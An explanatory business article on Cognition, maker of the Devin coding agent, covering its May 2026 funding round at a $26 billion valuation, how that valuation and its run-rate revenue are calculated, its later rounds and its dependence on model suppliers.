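# Cognition's $1 billion funding round at a $26 billion valuation (May 2026)

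## The company, its product and the May 2026 deal

Cognition is a San Francisco company that makes Devin, a coding agent. This is an AI system that takes a software task in plain language and plans, writes, runs and tests the code itself. On 27 May 2026 the company announced in *More Devins in More Places* (2026) that it had raised over $1 billion at a valuation of $26 billion. Investors had valued it at $10.2 billion eight months earlier. Cognition reported run-rate revenue (revenue from a recent short period, scaled up to a year) of $492 million, and said that 89% of the code its engineers commit is committed by Devin. Scott Wu, the chief executive, said the company never meant Devin to replace programmers.

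The venture capital firms Lux Capital, General Catalyst and 8VC led the round. A lead investor agrees the price and terms with the company, and the others generally invest on the same terms. Twelve existing investors also took part: the individuals Omri Casspi and Elad Gil, and the firms Founders Fund (which had led three earlier rounds), 137 Ventures, Alpha Wave, Avenir, Bain Capital Ventures, Conversion Capital, Definition Capital, Positive Sum, Soma Capital and Vitruvian. Ribbit Capital, Atreides and Layer Global invested in Cognition for the first time. Cognition did not disclose how much each investor put in.

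TechCrunch, in *AI coding startup Cognition raises $1B at $25B pre-money valuation*, named only Lux and General Catalyst as leads and listed 8VC among the returning shareholders. Cognition's own list, which also includes 8VC as a lead, is more trustworthy because the company signed the deal, and Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented it, names the same three. 8VC was both a lead and a returning shareholder, which probably explains the discrepancy. Latham & Watkins (2025) had listed both 8VC and Lux as existing investors in its notice of the previous round, so at least two of the three firms that set the new price held shares whose paper value rose with it. A new investor leading alone would have been a more independent check on the price, though the price could still be right, and insiders may well know the business better than anyone else.

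Cognition described its plans for the money only loosely and gave no budget for them. Its post mentions hiring and a shift to "self-driving software development", in which engineers define the problems and a group of Devins does the work. The Next Web's *Cognition just raised $1 billion at a $26 billion valuation* adds that the company wants to refine its own AI models, improve the customer experience and perhaps buy more companies. It also reports that Wu told Bloomberg Television the money lets Cognition stay independent.

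### One bug fix, from request to merged change

Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, gave the example of a fault in how sympy, a Python algebra library, calculates logarithms. Devin set up the code, reproduced the fault, then wrote and tested a fix. *Cognition*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes how such work reaches Devin and how it comes back.

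An engineer who notices a bug, such as a wrong logarithm, can tag Devin in a Slack thread and describe the problem. Devin looks through the code and draws up a plan, working on its own remote computer with a command shell, a code editor and a browser. Since version 2.0, released in April 2025, the engineer has been able to edit or approve that plan before the work begins, according to *Cognition*, a profile by Yuan and Chen (2026) for the research arm of the venture firm Contrary.

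Devin then runs the faulty calculation to confirm that it fails. Without a case that fails before the change and passes after it, nobody can tell whether the fix worked. Next, Devin edits the code and runs the program's tests, which also catch other functions the edit has broken. If a test fails, Devin changes its approach and tries again.

Once the tests pass, Devin saves its edit as a commit, a set of code changes stored with an author's name. The commit is on a separate line of work, so people who use the program still get the wrong logarithm. To get the fix into the program, Devin opens a pull request, a proposed code change that others review first. A colleague reads it on GitHub, the website where many teams keep their code, and might comment that the fix should also cover negative numbers. Devin responds with a second commit. When the reviewer is satisfied, she merges the pull request,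 which adds the change to the program. If she rejects it, Devin's commits still exist but the program doesn't change. Cognition's 89% figure is a share of committed code, and code is committed before it is reviewed.

Devin is a cloud agent, a coding agent that works on its own remote computer, so the engineer was free to do something else between the Slack message and the review. A local agent works inside the engineer's own code editor. To use one, the engineer would open the file that holds the logarithm function, ask for a correction and watch the lines change. Cognition sold both kinds at the time of the deal. Its editor, Windsurf, offered Devin alongside a local agent called Cascade, which SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Cognition more than doubles valuation in new $1B+ round* (2026) describes as suited to simpler jobs such as rewriting a single snippet. In June 2026 Cognition renamed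 the editor Devin Desktop and added a control panel for managing local and cloud agents together.

Sacra lists Devin's early uses as small bug fixes, unit tests (short programs that check one piece of code), documentation and repetitive conversions of old code, and notes that detailed requirements and a clear way of checking the output helped it succeed. By May 2026, SiliconANGLE reported, Cognition considered Devin able to automate most programming tasks that would take one developer up to three hours. Users have to split up anything larger. Yuan and Chen describe a version for big companies in which one "manager" Devin hands pieces to as many as ten "worker" Devins and the system combines their successful results. This suits work such as updating the same outdated instruction in hundreds of files, because each piece can be done and checked separately. It is much less suitable for a redesign,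 in which every piece depends on the others.

### What the $26 billion figure means

Investors paid about $1 billion for a small part of Cognition, and the $26 billion valuation applies their price to the whole company. Because a private company has no quoted share price, its valuation is calculated by multiplying the price per share that new investors agree to pay by the number of shares. A pre-money valuation includes only the shares that exist before the investment, while a post-money valuation also includes the new shares and so is higher by the amount of cash invested.

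Cognition announced a "$26B valuation". TechCrunch reported $25 billion pre-money, which is consistent with Cognition's figure once the roughly $1 billion raised is added. The $25 billion figure had already appeared a month earlier. On 23 April, SiliconANGLE's *Cognition, creator of the AI software engineer Devin, in talks to raise* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the company was in talks to raise "hundreds of millions of dollars or more" at that valuation.

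Suppose, using invented share numbers, that Cognition had 250 million shares and the investors agreed to pay $100 each. That values the company at $25 billion before the deal. Cognition issues 10 million new shares for $1 billion and now has 260 million shares worth $26 billion. The new shares are 10/260 of the total, or about 3.8%. (A common mistake is to divide by the pre-money value, which gives 4%.) A founder with 26 million shares goes from owning 10.4% of the company to 10%, but the shares are still worth $2.6 billion on paper. Since Cognition raised "over" $1 billion, the stake it sold is probably a little above 3.8%.

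The difference between pre-money and post-money valuations also matters when comparing rounds. Cognition's post-money valuation rose by $15.8 billion, from $10.2 billion in September 2025 to $26 billion in May 2026, but about $1 billion of that is the new cash. It is fairer to compare $10.2 billion with the pre-money valuation of $25 billion. By that measure, the existing business was worth about 2.45 times as much in May as in September.

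Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and employees are paid if the company is later sold at a low price. An ordinary share is then worth less than the headline valuation implies. Cognition's announcement does not include any such terms, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### From the founding to the purchase of Windsurf

Scott Wu, Steven Hao and Walden Yan founded Cognition. All three had won gold medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and Wu had won three. He had also co-founded Lunchclub, a professional networking platform. Hao came from Scale AI, an AI data company. Yan left Harvard in 2023, after spending a summer working on Cursor, a code editor that now competes with Cognition's products.

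Accounts of the founding date differ. Yuan and Chen give November 2023, and The Next Web and Sacra also give 2023. Cognition (2026), a company post on its revenue, dates the start to January 2024. Wu had also written in September 2025 that he and his colleagues founded the company "last year", in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Cognition Raises $400 Million to Bolster AI Agent Efforts*. According to Yuan and Chen, however, the team was already using Devin shortly before Christmas 2023, when it handed over a server problem it had struggled with for hours and Devin found and deleted a faulty system file. The founders were most likely working together before the date they now give for the company's start. The two dates are about two months apart, and the difference does not affect the deal.

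Cognition introduced Devin on 12 March 2024, calling it the first AI software engineer. The company published demonstrations, including the sympy repair, and reported that Devin had solved 13.86% of a sample of real problems from open-source projects without help, compared with 1.96% for the best earlier system. The demonstration video drew more than 30 million views on X. The next month, the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs disputed one of the demonstrations in detail. At first, customers could use Devin only by invitation. General sales began in December 2024 at $500 a month per team.

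Buying Windsurf in July 2025 gave Cognition a code editor and a much larger business. According to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*, Bloomberg reported in early May 2025 that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf for $3 billion, then reported on 11 July that the deal was off. Windsurf's chief executive and several colleagues went to Google instead, under a $2.4 billion agreement that also licensed Windsurf's technology to Google. Three days later, Cognition announced that it would buy the rest of Windsurf.

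Descriptions of what Cognition bought after Google's hires differ slightly. TechCrunch called it "the remaining bits", while Wilson Sonsini (2025), Windsurf's law firm, wrote that the deal "brings the full Windsurf team to Cognition", which must mean the team that remained after those hires. The assets are not in dispute. Latham & Watkins (2025), which acted for Cognition, lists the intellectual property, product, trademark and brand, business and people. Cognition did not disclose the price. The American Bazaar reported at the time that Windsurf brought at least 350 corporate customers and $82 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions. Devin's annual recurring revenue was $73 million in June 2025. These figures support Cognition's later statement, quoted by VentureBeat, that the purchase "more than doubled" its recurring revenue.

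### The earlier rounds and the disputed total

The table's 2024 figures come from Yuan and Chen. The March 2025 figures come from Bloomberg's reporting, which SiliconANGLE (2025) summarised when Cognition bought Windsurf. Bloomberg's *Cognition AI Reaches $10 Billion Valuation With New Funding* (2025) matches the law firm's account of the September round.

| Date | Sum raised | Valuation | Lead investors |
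|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | $21 million | $350 million | Founders Fund |
| April 2024 | $175 million | about $2 billion | Founders Fund |
| March 2025 | undisclosed, reportedly "hundreds of millions of dollars" | $4 billion | 8VC |
| September 2025 | over $400 million | $10.2 billion (post-money) | Founders Fund |
| May 2026 | over $1 billion | $26 billion (post-money) | Lux Capital, General Catalyst, 8VC |

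The last two steps to $26 billion each multiplied the valuation by about 2.55. The second is more impressive, because Cognition bought Windsurf between March and September 2025 and part of the first increase came from that acquisition. The step to $26 billion had no purchase of that size behind it. The valuation rose again to $48 billion in September 2026, according to Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026), and to $78 billion in December, according to Cognition (2026).

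Sources disagree on how much Cognition had raised by May 2026. The Next Web gives a total of more than $2.5 billion, but the four sums that Cognition disclosed come to about $1.6 billion. The March 2025 round explains some of the difference. Yuan and Chen put the total after September 2025 at $896 million, which is $300 million more than the disclosed sums up to then, and that gap would fit a round of "hundreds of millions". Adding the $1 billion from May 2026 brings the total to about $1.9 billion, which leaves about $600 million of The Next Web's figure unexplained.

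A company directory, Komo's *How much has Cognition raised?*, attributes the excess to secondary sales, in which existing shareholders sell their own shares and keep the proceeds. Such sales would be ordinary at a startup whose value is rising this fast, but Komo cites no source for them. A larger May round probably doesn't explain the excess either, because adding $1.6 billion to $25 billion would give $26.6 billion, which Cognition is unlikely to have rounded down. Sacra's profile adds to the doubt because it still lists total funding of $2.5 billion after the September 2026 round, which alone raised more than $2 billion. Either Sacra has not updated its figure or it counts something else. Named rounds up to May 2026 add up to $1.6 billion, but $1.9 billion is the better estimate of what investors had put in by then.

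## What a price of 53 times revenue assumes

Cognition's $26 billion valuation is about 53 times its run-rate revenue of $492 million. Investors use this ratio, called a revenue multiple, to compare growing companies without steady profits. If Cognition's sales stayed flat and it had no costs, a buyer of the whole company would need about 53 years to earn back the price. The price therefore makes sense only if sales grow a great deal and the company eventually keeps a good part of them as profit.

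### How a run rate works

A run rate of $492 million a year corresponds to about $41 million in one month. Suppose, with invented figures, that Cognition normally bills $30 million a month, and that several banks run one-off code conversions in May that add $11 million. If June's revenue returns to $30 million, the run rate drops to $360 million, and the $26 billion valuation is 72 times revenue instead of 53.

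Subscriptions are less prone to this, because customers pay the same amount each month until they cancel. Cognition sells both subscriptions and metered use, but does not publish the split between them. Sacra lists individual plans at $20 and $200 a month, team plans from $80 a month plus $40 for each full developer seat, and negotiated prices for large companies. Customers who use up their plan's allowance can buy more at the rates that model makers charge outside developers. According to Komo, contracts with large companies meter use in Agent Compute Units, Cognition's measure of the computing work Devin does. The biggest customers therefore probably have the bills that vary most from month to month.

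A run rate also depends on the period it annualises. *Annualized Enron Rate* (Zitron, 2026), an attack on the AI industry's use of run rates, quotes the Financial Times on Anthropic's method, which annualises the last 28 days of pay-by-use revenue and adds recurring subscriptions. It also quotes a newsletter, Irrational Analysis, which described a second Anthropic figure that some investors preferred, calculated by multiplying revenue on 31 July by 365. In a business growing 19% a month, revenue on the last day is about 8% above the average for the last 28 days, so the one-day method gives a higher figure. It also assumes that weekend revenue matches weekday revenue, because 31 July 2026 was a Friday.

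How OpenAI counted sales through partners made a much bigger difference. Its annualised revenue was reported as $70 billion in September 2026, but in October it turned out to be $50 billion by the company's usual method. The higher figure included the full value of sales through cloud partners instead of only OpenAI's share. Cognition has partners too. The consulting firms Infosys and Cognizant build Devin into the services they sell, and in November 2026 Cognition signed an alliance with McKinsey to sell Devin to large firms. Cognition has not specified in its funding announcements whether run-rate revenue includes a partner's cut, or what period it annualises. On 25 September it announced that it had crossed $1 billion in run-rate revenue that same day, which suggests that it recalculates the figure daily from recent revenue.

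### Three rounds at nearly the same multiple

In September 2026, Cognition raised over $2 billion at a $48 billion valuation. Two new investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Accel, led the round alongside Founders Fund, General Catalyst and Avenir, so this price had an outside check that the May price lacked. In December, the company raised over $3 billion at a $78 billion valuation from a group led by Founders Fund, General Catalyst, Lightspeed, Khosla Ventures and Avenir. The table uses the run rates that Cognition gave in September and December.

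| Round | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Revenue multiple | Monthly growth since the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2026 | $26 billion | $492 million | about 53 | |
| 8 September 2026 | $48 billion | almost $900 million | about 53 | about 19% |
| 3 December 2026 | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion | at most 56 | about 17% |

The growth rates are compounded monthly. Between May and September the run rate rose by a factor of 1.83 in 104 days, or 3.4 months, which is 19% a month. From September to December it rose by a factor of 1.56 in 2.8 months, or 17% a month. Since the September figure was "almost" $900 million and the December figure "over" $1.4 billion, the first rate is slightly too high and the second slightly too low, so the slowdown may be smaller than it looks. Even at 17% a month, revenue would multiply by about six and a half in a year.

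In May, according to The Next Web, Cognition was aiming to cross $1 billion in annualised revenue later in the year, and it reached that figure in four months.

Dina (2026), in *Cognition hit $48bn without paying a higher multiple*, finds the September figures reassuring. In a bubble, investors typically pay more and more for each dollar of revenue. Here they paid the same multiple for almost twice the revenue, so the price rose only as fast as revenue, at least on the company's own unaudited figures.

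The pattern probably goes back further than Dina traces it. In the summer of 2025, Devin and Windsurf together had a run rate of about $155 million. 虎嗅网's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026), a Chinese business news article, reports that their combined revenue from business customers grew by more than 30% in the seven weeks after Cognition bought Windsurf. If all revenue grew by 30%, the total was about $200 million when investors valued Cognition at $10.2 billion that September. The multiple was then between 51 and 66, and it has stayed in roughly that range since.

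A steady multiple is still generous for a company that is getting bigger. Investors pay 53 times revenue for future growth, and a company with $1.4 billion of revenue needs far more new business than one with $492 million to grow by the same percentage. By December growth had slowed a little and the multiple had edged up. Cursor, the rival code editor, had $2 billion in annual recurring revenue when SpaceX agreed on a right to buy it for $60 billion, or 30 times revenue. Cognition's faster recent growth might justify the difference, but the comparison shows that 53 times revenue was a high price even among coding startups.

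The multiple depends on which year's revenue is used. If Cognition's revenue grew steadily after it bought Windsurf, the company took in roughly $260 million in the twelve months before the May deal, and investors valued it at about 100 times that. The price seems much less extreme when compared with revenue after the deal. If the run rate rose smoothly between announcements, Cognition took in about $460 million between 27 May and 3 December, nearly the $492 million that the May run rate implied for a full year. So far, the May run rate has been too low an estimate of revenue for the year that followed.

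### The 13-fold rise and Windsurf

The Next Web reported that Cognition's run rate grew 13-fold in a year, from $37 million in May 2025 to $492 million. In a television interview posted on Dailymotion, the presenter recalled a run rate of about $37 million exactly a year earlier, and Wu replied that it was now close to $500 million. Cognition bought Windsurf in July 2025, so only the later figure includes Windsurf's revenue.

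SiliconANGLE used a different starting point, $73 million in June 2025, which makes the rise 6.7-fold. That figure also predates the purchase. The $37 million in May and the $73 million in June may be nearly two months apart, in which case growth of 40% a month would explain the difference. Devin's average growth was faster than that. SiliconANGLE's *AI coding startup Cognition raises $400M+ at $10.2B valuation* (2025) gives its annual recurring revenue as $1 million in September 2024, which implies average growth of about 61% a month up to June.

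For a fair comparison, the starting figure should also include Windsurf's revenue. Wu put it at $82 million a year when he announced the purchase, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025). He later wrote that the two companies shared fewer than 5% of their business customers, so adding their revenues involves little double counting. Including Windsurf raises the starting figure to $119 million and lowers growth over the year from 13-fold to 4.1-fold.

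That slightly understates the combined business's growth, because $82 million is a July figure and Windsurf's revenue from business customers had been doubling every quarter. If all its revenue had grown at that pace, Windsurf would have had about $52 million in May 2025, and the combined business would have grown 5.5-fold over the following year. The true figure is probably between the two.

Another way to remove the effect of the purchase is to subtract Windsurf's $82 million from the $492 million, which leaves $410 million and an 11-fold rise. But this counts everything Windsurf's customers have bought since July 2025 as Devin revenue, including more Windsurf. Cognition does not report the two products separately, and any split would be partly arbitrary because the Windsurf editor now gives access to Devin.

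From the combined $155 million in the summer of 2025, revenue grew between 11% and 12% a month until May 2026, then 19% a month until September and 17% a month until December. Neither of the later funding announcements mentions an acquisition. So the 13-fold figure greatly exaggerated Cognition's growth before the May deal, but growth after the deal was faster than the corrected figure suggested.

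### Why usage grew faster than revenue

WinBuzzer's *Cognition Raises $1B as AI Coding Agent Devin Revenue Nears $492M* (2026) attributes the $492 million to six months of 50% monthly "corporate growth". If revenue had grown that fast, it would have multiplied by 11.4 in six months, and Cognition's run rate in November 2025 would have been only $43 million. Devin and Windsurf were already earning far more than that together that summer. The 50% must therefore describe something other than revenue, and 虎嗅网 identifies it as growth in business customers' use of Devin.

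Cognition similarly claimed in its May announcement that enterprise usage had grown more than tenfold since the start of the year. Growth of 50% a month would give only a sevenfold rise between 1 January and 27 May, a little under five months. A tenfold rise needs about 60% a month. The two claims are consistent if usage barely grew in December, when many engineers are on holiday, or if Cognition rounded its monthly rate down. Both describe the same growth, so the second adds little to the first.

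Usage can rise much faster than revenue. A customer that has used only a fifth of its allowance can use Devin five times as much without paying more. Large customers may negotiate a lower price per unit as they buy more. The usage claims also cover only business customers, while the revenue includes individual subscriptions and the code editor. The same work can also get cheaper. Cognition said in December that it had made Devin sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient.

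Usage continued to grow faster than revenue after the May deal, according to a company statement reported in Pulse 2.0's *Cognition Raises Over $2 Billion At $48 Billion Valuation*. Between September and December, the number of Devin pull requests customers merged each day rose by 95%, while the revenue run rate rose by about 56%, so revenue per merged pull request fell by about a fifth. This is only a rough measure of price, since some revenue comes from work that may never produce a pull request, such as security scans.

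Customers' efforts to spend less are a more direct threat to investors than falling prices, which need not worry them if costs fall as quickly. The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* describes large companies capping their employees' use of AI, switching to smaller and cheaper models, and using software that sends only the hardest requests to the most expensive ones. A customer who pays by use can halve its bill with a new internal rule, without having to cancel or downgrade as a subscriber would. A run rate would not show that cut in advance, because it assumes recent revenue will continue.

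### How much growth the price needs

Suppose a fund that bought shares in May wants a return of 20% a year for five years. Its investment has to grow to about 2.49 times its original value, so Cognition has to be worth about $65 billion in May 2031. By then growth will presumably have slowed, and buyers will pay a lower multiple. If they pay 10 times revenue, Cognition needs sales of $6.5 billion, 13 times the May run rate, which requires growth of 67% a year for five years.

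The multiple of 10 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Revenue multiple in 2031 | Yearly sales needed | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $3.2 billion | 46% |
| 10 | $6.5 billion | 67% |
| 5 | $12.9 billion | 92% |

These calculations leave out dilution, the shrinking of each investor's percentage as the company issues new shares to later investors and staff. If the fund's stake shrinks by a fifth over the five years, Cognition must be worth $81 billion for the fund to get the same return. At 10 times revenue, that means sales of $8.1 billion and growth of 75% a year.

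Cognition has already achieved a good part of this growth. Its run rate was $1.4 billion in December 2026, and it would need to grow about 41% a year to reach $6.5 billion by May 2031. The May investors don't need growth to stay anywhere near the autumn's pace of 17% a month, which would get the company there in ten months.

For the same 20% return, the December investors need Cognition to be worth $194 billion in December 2031. At 10 times revenue, that requires $19.4 billion of sales, or growth of 69% a year. That rate is close to the one the May investors started with, but the company is now almost three times as large, so it has to add $18 billion of yearly sales, compared with $6 billion at the May price. Whether it can do that depends mostly on how well it competes with the model makers, which sell coding agents of their own.

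### Why the headline valuation can be too high

A headline valuation prices every share like the newest preferred shares, whose price includes the value of their protections. The May example used invented numbers: 10 million new shares at $100 each and 250 million older ones, for a headline valuation of $26 billion. If the business then did badly and another company bought it for $5.2 billion, an equal split would give $20 a share. If the new investors had a right to their money back first, they would take $1 billion, leaving $16.80 for each older share. That right made the new shares safer from the start, so $100 was too high a price for the older ones.

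Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, measured how much this matters. They took the terms of each share class from the legal filings of 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, and used a model to value each class separately. The reported valuations were on average 48% above the fair values they estimated. If Cognition's $26 billion valuation were overstated by the same percentage, its fair value would be about $17.6 billion, or 36 times revenue.

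The average may be a poor guide to Cognition, however. Investors had put in about $2.5 billion by May according to The Next Web, or roughly $1.9 billion if you add up the individual rounds. That is 7% to 10% of the valuation, so a simple right to get the money back would matter only if the company's value collapsed. The largest overstatements in the study came from stronger terms, such as a guaranteed return if the company goes public. A startup that investors are competing to fund has little reason to offer such terms, though Cognition has not published its own.

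Prices for existing shares offer a weak check on the valuation. TrueUp, a site that tracks technology companies and their job openings, showed an estimated value of $30.2 billion on 30 June 2026 based on secondary sales, 16% above the May valuation. This is only an estimate, and buyers may have expected another round, but there is no sign in it that they wanted a discount.

### What Cognition spends

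Revenue multiples ignore costs, the area with the least available information. According to Komo, Cognition said around the time of its September 2025 round that its total net burn since its founding was under $20 million. Net burn is the cash a company spends minus the cash it takes in from customers. That was very little for a company that had raised hundreds of millions of dollars by then.

The picture had changed by August 2026, when The Information published *Inside Cognition's Booming Growth, High Cash Burn*. The most specific figure attributed to The Information is second-hand. *Cognition AI Hit $48B. The Real Story Is Who's Already Deploying* (Ellison, 2026) cites it as reporting that Cognition spent roughly $800 million a year on computing, mostly to lease clusters of Nvidia servers. Ellison's article needs caution because its publisher, Forkast, calls its writers "minds" and they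 appear to be AI systems. The article also repeats a projection that annual recurring revenue would reach $4 billion to $5 billion by the end of 2026, though Cognition's run rate was only a little over $1.4 billion in early December.

If the $800 million is roughly right, computing took up almost nine-tenths of the September run rate. The remaining $100 million a year would have had to cover about 340 employees, offices in nine cities and everything else, so Cognition was almost certainly losing money. The $800 million may or may not include what the company pays OpenAI and Anthropic for their models. It probably includes some computing for training Cognition's own models, which the company could cut back without turning customers away.

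This affects what a dollar of revenue is worth. At 53 times revenue, a company that keeps 80 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving its customers is priced at 66 times what it keeps, while one that keeps only 20 cents is priced at 265 times. Cognition does not disclose how much it keeps. If the share is low, the multiple of 10 in the example above would also be too high, because buyers of a mature company pay for its profits.

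High spending would explain why Cognition raised money three times in about six months. *Cognition funding talks value the Devin maker at $75bn* (Dina, 2026) reports that Zitron responded to news of the third round by asking why the company needed $5 billion. The total for the year came to over $6 billion, which at $800 million a year would pay for more than seven years of computing even if Cognition had no customers. The company must therefore be planning to spend much faster, make acquisitions or hold a large reserve. In December it named two priorities, software security and agents that work as a team of coworkers, but gave no budget for either.

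### Zitron's objection and Nvidia's two roles

Zitron objects more broadly that annualised figures are useful only to a company and its investors. He accepts annualising revenue from subscriptions and steady contracts, but argues that pay-by-use revenue does not recur in the same way, and that a company can hide a fall by annualising its best period.

He is right that the multiple depends on a figure nobody outside the company can check. If Cognition's run rate in May was 20% too high, investors paid about 63 times revenue instead of 53. His argument is weaker against the growth, because if Cognition overstated every run rate by the same 20%, the growth rate would still be correct. Choosing a flattering month could not make flat sales look like a rise from $492 million to $1.4 billion. Cognition would have had to exaggerate more each time, and by December almost two-thirds of the total would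 have been fictitious.

Zitron's record as a forecaster is poor. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked his past predictions, including a November 2024 talk in which he called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Zitron's record is a good reason to discount his predictions of collapse, but his point about undefined run rates does not depend on any forecast.

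Another doubt about the revenue is that some of it may come from one of Cognition's investors. Cognition's September announcement names Nvidia as a customer that uses Devin in chip design. Dina lists Nvidia as an investor in that round, and Pulse 2.0 and Sacra also list it as an investor. Cognition's list of investors does not include Nvidia, but the three outlets are probably right. If Ellison's account of the computing costs is correct, Nvidia also benefits when Cognition leases servers that run on its chips. Some of Nvidia's investment could then return to it through those leases, and some of what it pays for Devin would raise the value of its shares in Cognition.

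At 53 times revenue, each $1 million a customer spends per year adds $53 million to the valuation, so an investor who is also a customer has a motive to buy more than it needs. Nothing suggests that Nvidia did so, and Dina points out that investing in one's customers is not improper. Cognition has not disclosed how much Nvidia pays, but even $50 million a year would be less than 6% of the September run rate. Nvidia was also not on the May list of investors, so this motive cannot explain the original multiple of 53.

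### A rising price in a falling market

While Cognition's valuation rose from $48 billion to $78 billion, listed AI companies lost value. Zitron notes that the markets dropped in October on the news about OpenAI's lower revenue figure. The PHLX index of chip companies lost about a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*, December 2026). Dina reports that investors made offers in October valuing Cognition at $70 billion to $80 billion, and held talks in November at $75 billion.

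Part of the explanation may be that chip companies depend on spending on data centres, while Cognition's run rate grew by more than half that autumn. The two markets also work differently. Anyone who thinks a listed company is overpriced can sell its shares or bet against them, and the price falls. A private company needs only enough willing buyers to fill its round, and those who think the price is too high stay out. According to Dina, most of the interest in November came from investors who already owned shares in Cognition.

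The public market still matters to them, because funds usually get their money out through a listing or a sale to a listed company. If buyers in 2031 pay 5 times revenue instead of 10, the December investors need revenue to grow 94% a year, up from 69%, to get their 20% return.

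## Whether an independent agent company can hold its place

Devin relies on AI models that Cognition buys from other companies, and the biggest suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, sell their own coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In autumn 2026, Anthropic added Duet and OpenAI added Dots, both general-purpose agents that run continuously and can pass software work to coding agents. Shao (2026) writes in *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* that a better model makes Devin more capable, but a better Claude Code or Codex gives customers less reason to also pay for Devin.

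Cognition has relied on other companies' models from the start. Early versions of Devin ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, according to VentureBeat. Cognition calls itself an "agent lab", meaning a company that builds agents mainly on leading general AI models from several suppliers. The investors in the May round needed years of fast growth, so they were betting that such a company can keep its customers while its suppliers compete for them.

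### What suppliers control

A coding agent keeps rereading its instructions, the program's files and its own earlier steps. Model makers keep recently read text in a cache and charge less for reading it again. In August 2026 Anthropic charged $0.25 per million cached tokens (a token is a word or part of one) for its new Fable 5.1 model, a quarter of the standard cache rate. According to Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026), a typical task in its tests rereads about 3 million tokens, so the new rate cut the cost of the task from $4.99 to $2.68. Cognition benefited from the lower rate, but Anthropic sets it, and the same task would cost 86% more if Anthropic went back to the standard rate.

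A model maker can also undercut its customers. Suppose Anthropic spends $1.20 (an invented figure) on computing for that task. Cognition has to charge more than $2.68 to make money on it, while Anthropic could charge $2 through Claude Code and make 80 cents. But Anthropic would make $1.48 by selling the model to Cognition at full price, so it would earn 68 cents less per task by undercutting. Undercutting makes sense only if it wins customers who would otherwise have used another company's models, or who go on to buy more.

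Anthropic's and OpenAI's engineers also see new models before outside developers do, and can design an agent around a model that is still in training. Cognition narrows this gap by working closely with its suppliers. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026) reports that Silas Alberti, Cognition's head of research, has tested nearly every Claude model inside Devin. Anthropic presumably still decides when outside testing can begin.

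Suppliers also decide who may use a model and for what. Some large companies insist on zero data retention, an agreement that the supplier will not store their data. Cognition could not offer those customers Fable models until Anthropic granted a temporary exemption. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a policy that had covertly limited the use of Fable 5 for AI research (Goldman, 2026). A hidden limit would be a particular problem for Cognition, whose service depends on knowing which model is best at each task, though Goldman's report does not concern the company.

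Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 three days after its public release. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reported that the US government had ordered the company to block foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. Access later returned. Having several suppliers helped Cognition during the cutoff, because Devin could switch to another company's model, while Claude Code had to fall back on an older Claude.

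### Anthropic's restriction of Windsurf

Anthropic had already used its control over access against Windsurf in June 2025, a few weeks before Cognition bought the company. With less than a week's notice, it cut nearly all the capacity Windsurf bought directly for the Claude 3.x models. In *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Cognition still publishes, Windsurf told users that it had been willing to pay for the capacity, and that other companies hosting Claude could supply some, but not enough. Free users now needed keys from their own Anthropic accounts to use the Claude 3.x models, and Windsurf discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter as a substitute.

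Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying the company. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned limited computing resources. By 16 July, two days after Cognition announced that it was buying Windsurf instead, all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. The timing suggests that ownership mattered much more than computing resources, because a shortage would hardly have ended in the same week.

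This supports Cognition's wish to stay independent, because if one model maker bought it, the others might stop selling to it. But Kaplan's reasoning was that Anthropic saw no future in supplying a direct competitor, and Devin now competes directly with Claude Code and Duet. Anthropic could cut Cognition off for the same reason at any time. So far it has instead promoted Cognition as an exemplary customer. If it cut Cognition off, Anthropic would lose Cognition's business and send much of it to OpenAI and Google, so the threat is probably small as long as those companies have comparable models to sell.

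### What neutrality is worth

Cognition argues that customers want the right model for each job, and that a company that sells its own models is unlikely to recommend a rival's. Cognition tests models on more than 100 categories of software task and uses the results to choose models for Devin. Walden Yan, one of its founders, told Anthropic that a long set of these tests lets the company swap in a new model without losing behaviour that users rely on. Easy switching also gives Cognition some bargaining power, because a supplier that raises its price may lose the work.

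Choosing between models is more valuable when the models differ more. Cognition's *Kimi K3 is now available in Devin* ranks models on FrontierCode, the company's own test of whether code is good enough to merge. The top five came from three companies and scored between 58.2 and 64.9. Gaps this small make Cognition less dependent on any one supplier, but they also make the choice between suppliers less valuable to a customer. If several models can do the job almost equally well, the main reason to have someone choose between them is price.

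Devin's integration into large companies' systems may be a more lasting advantage. Administrators set which code and tools each agent can reach, and network controls are meant to stop agents from sending data out without permission. A bank that has approved all this for Devin would have to repeat much of the work for a replacement. According to Shao, 14,000 Citigroup engineers use Devin, which suggests how large a switch could be.

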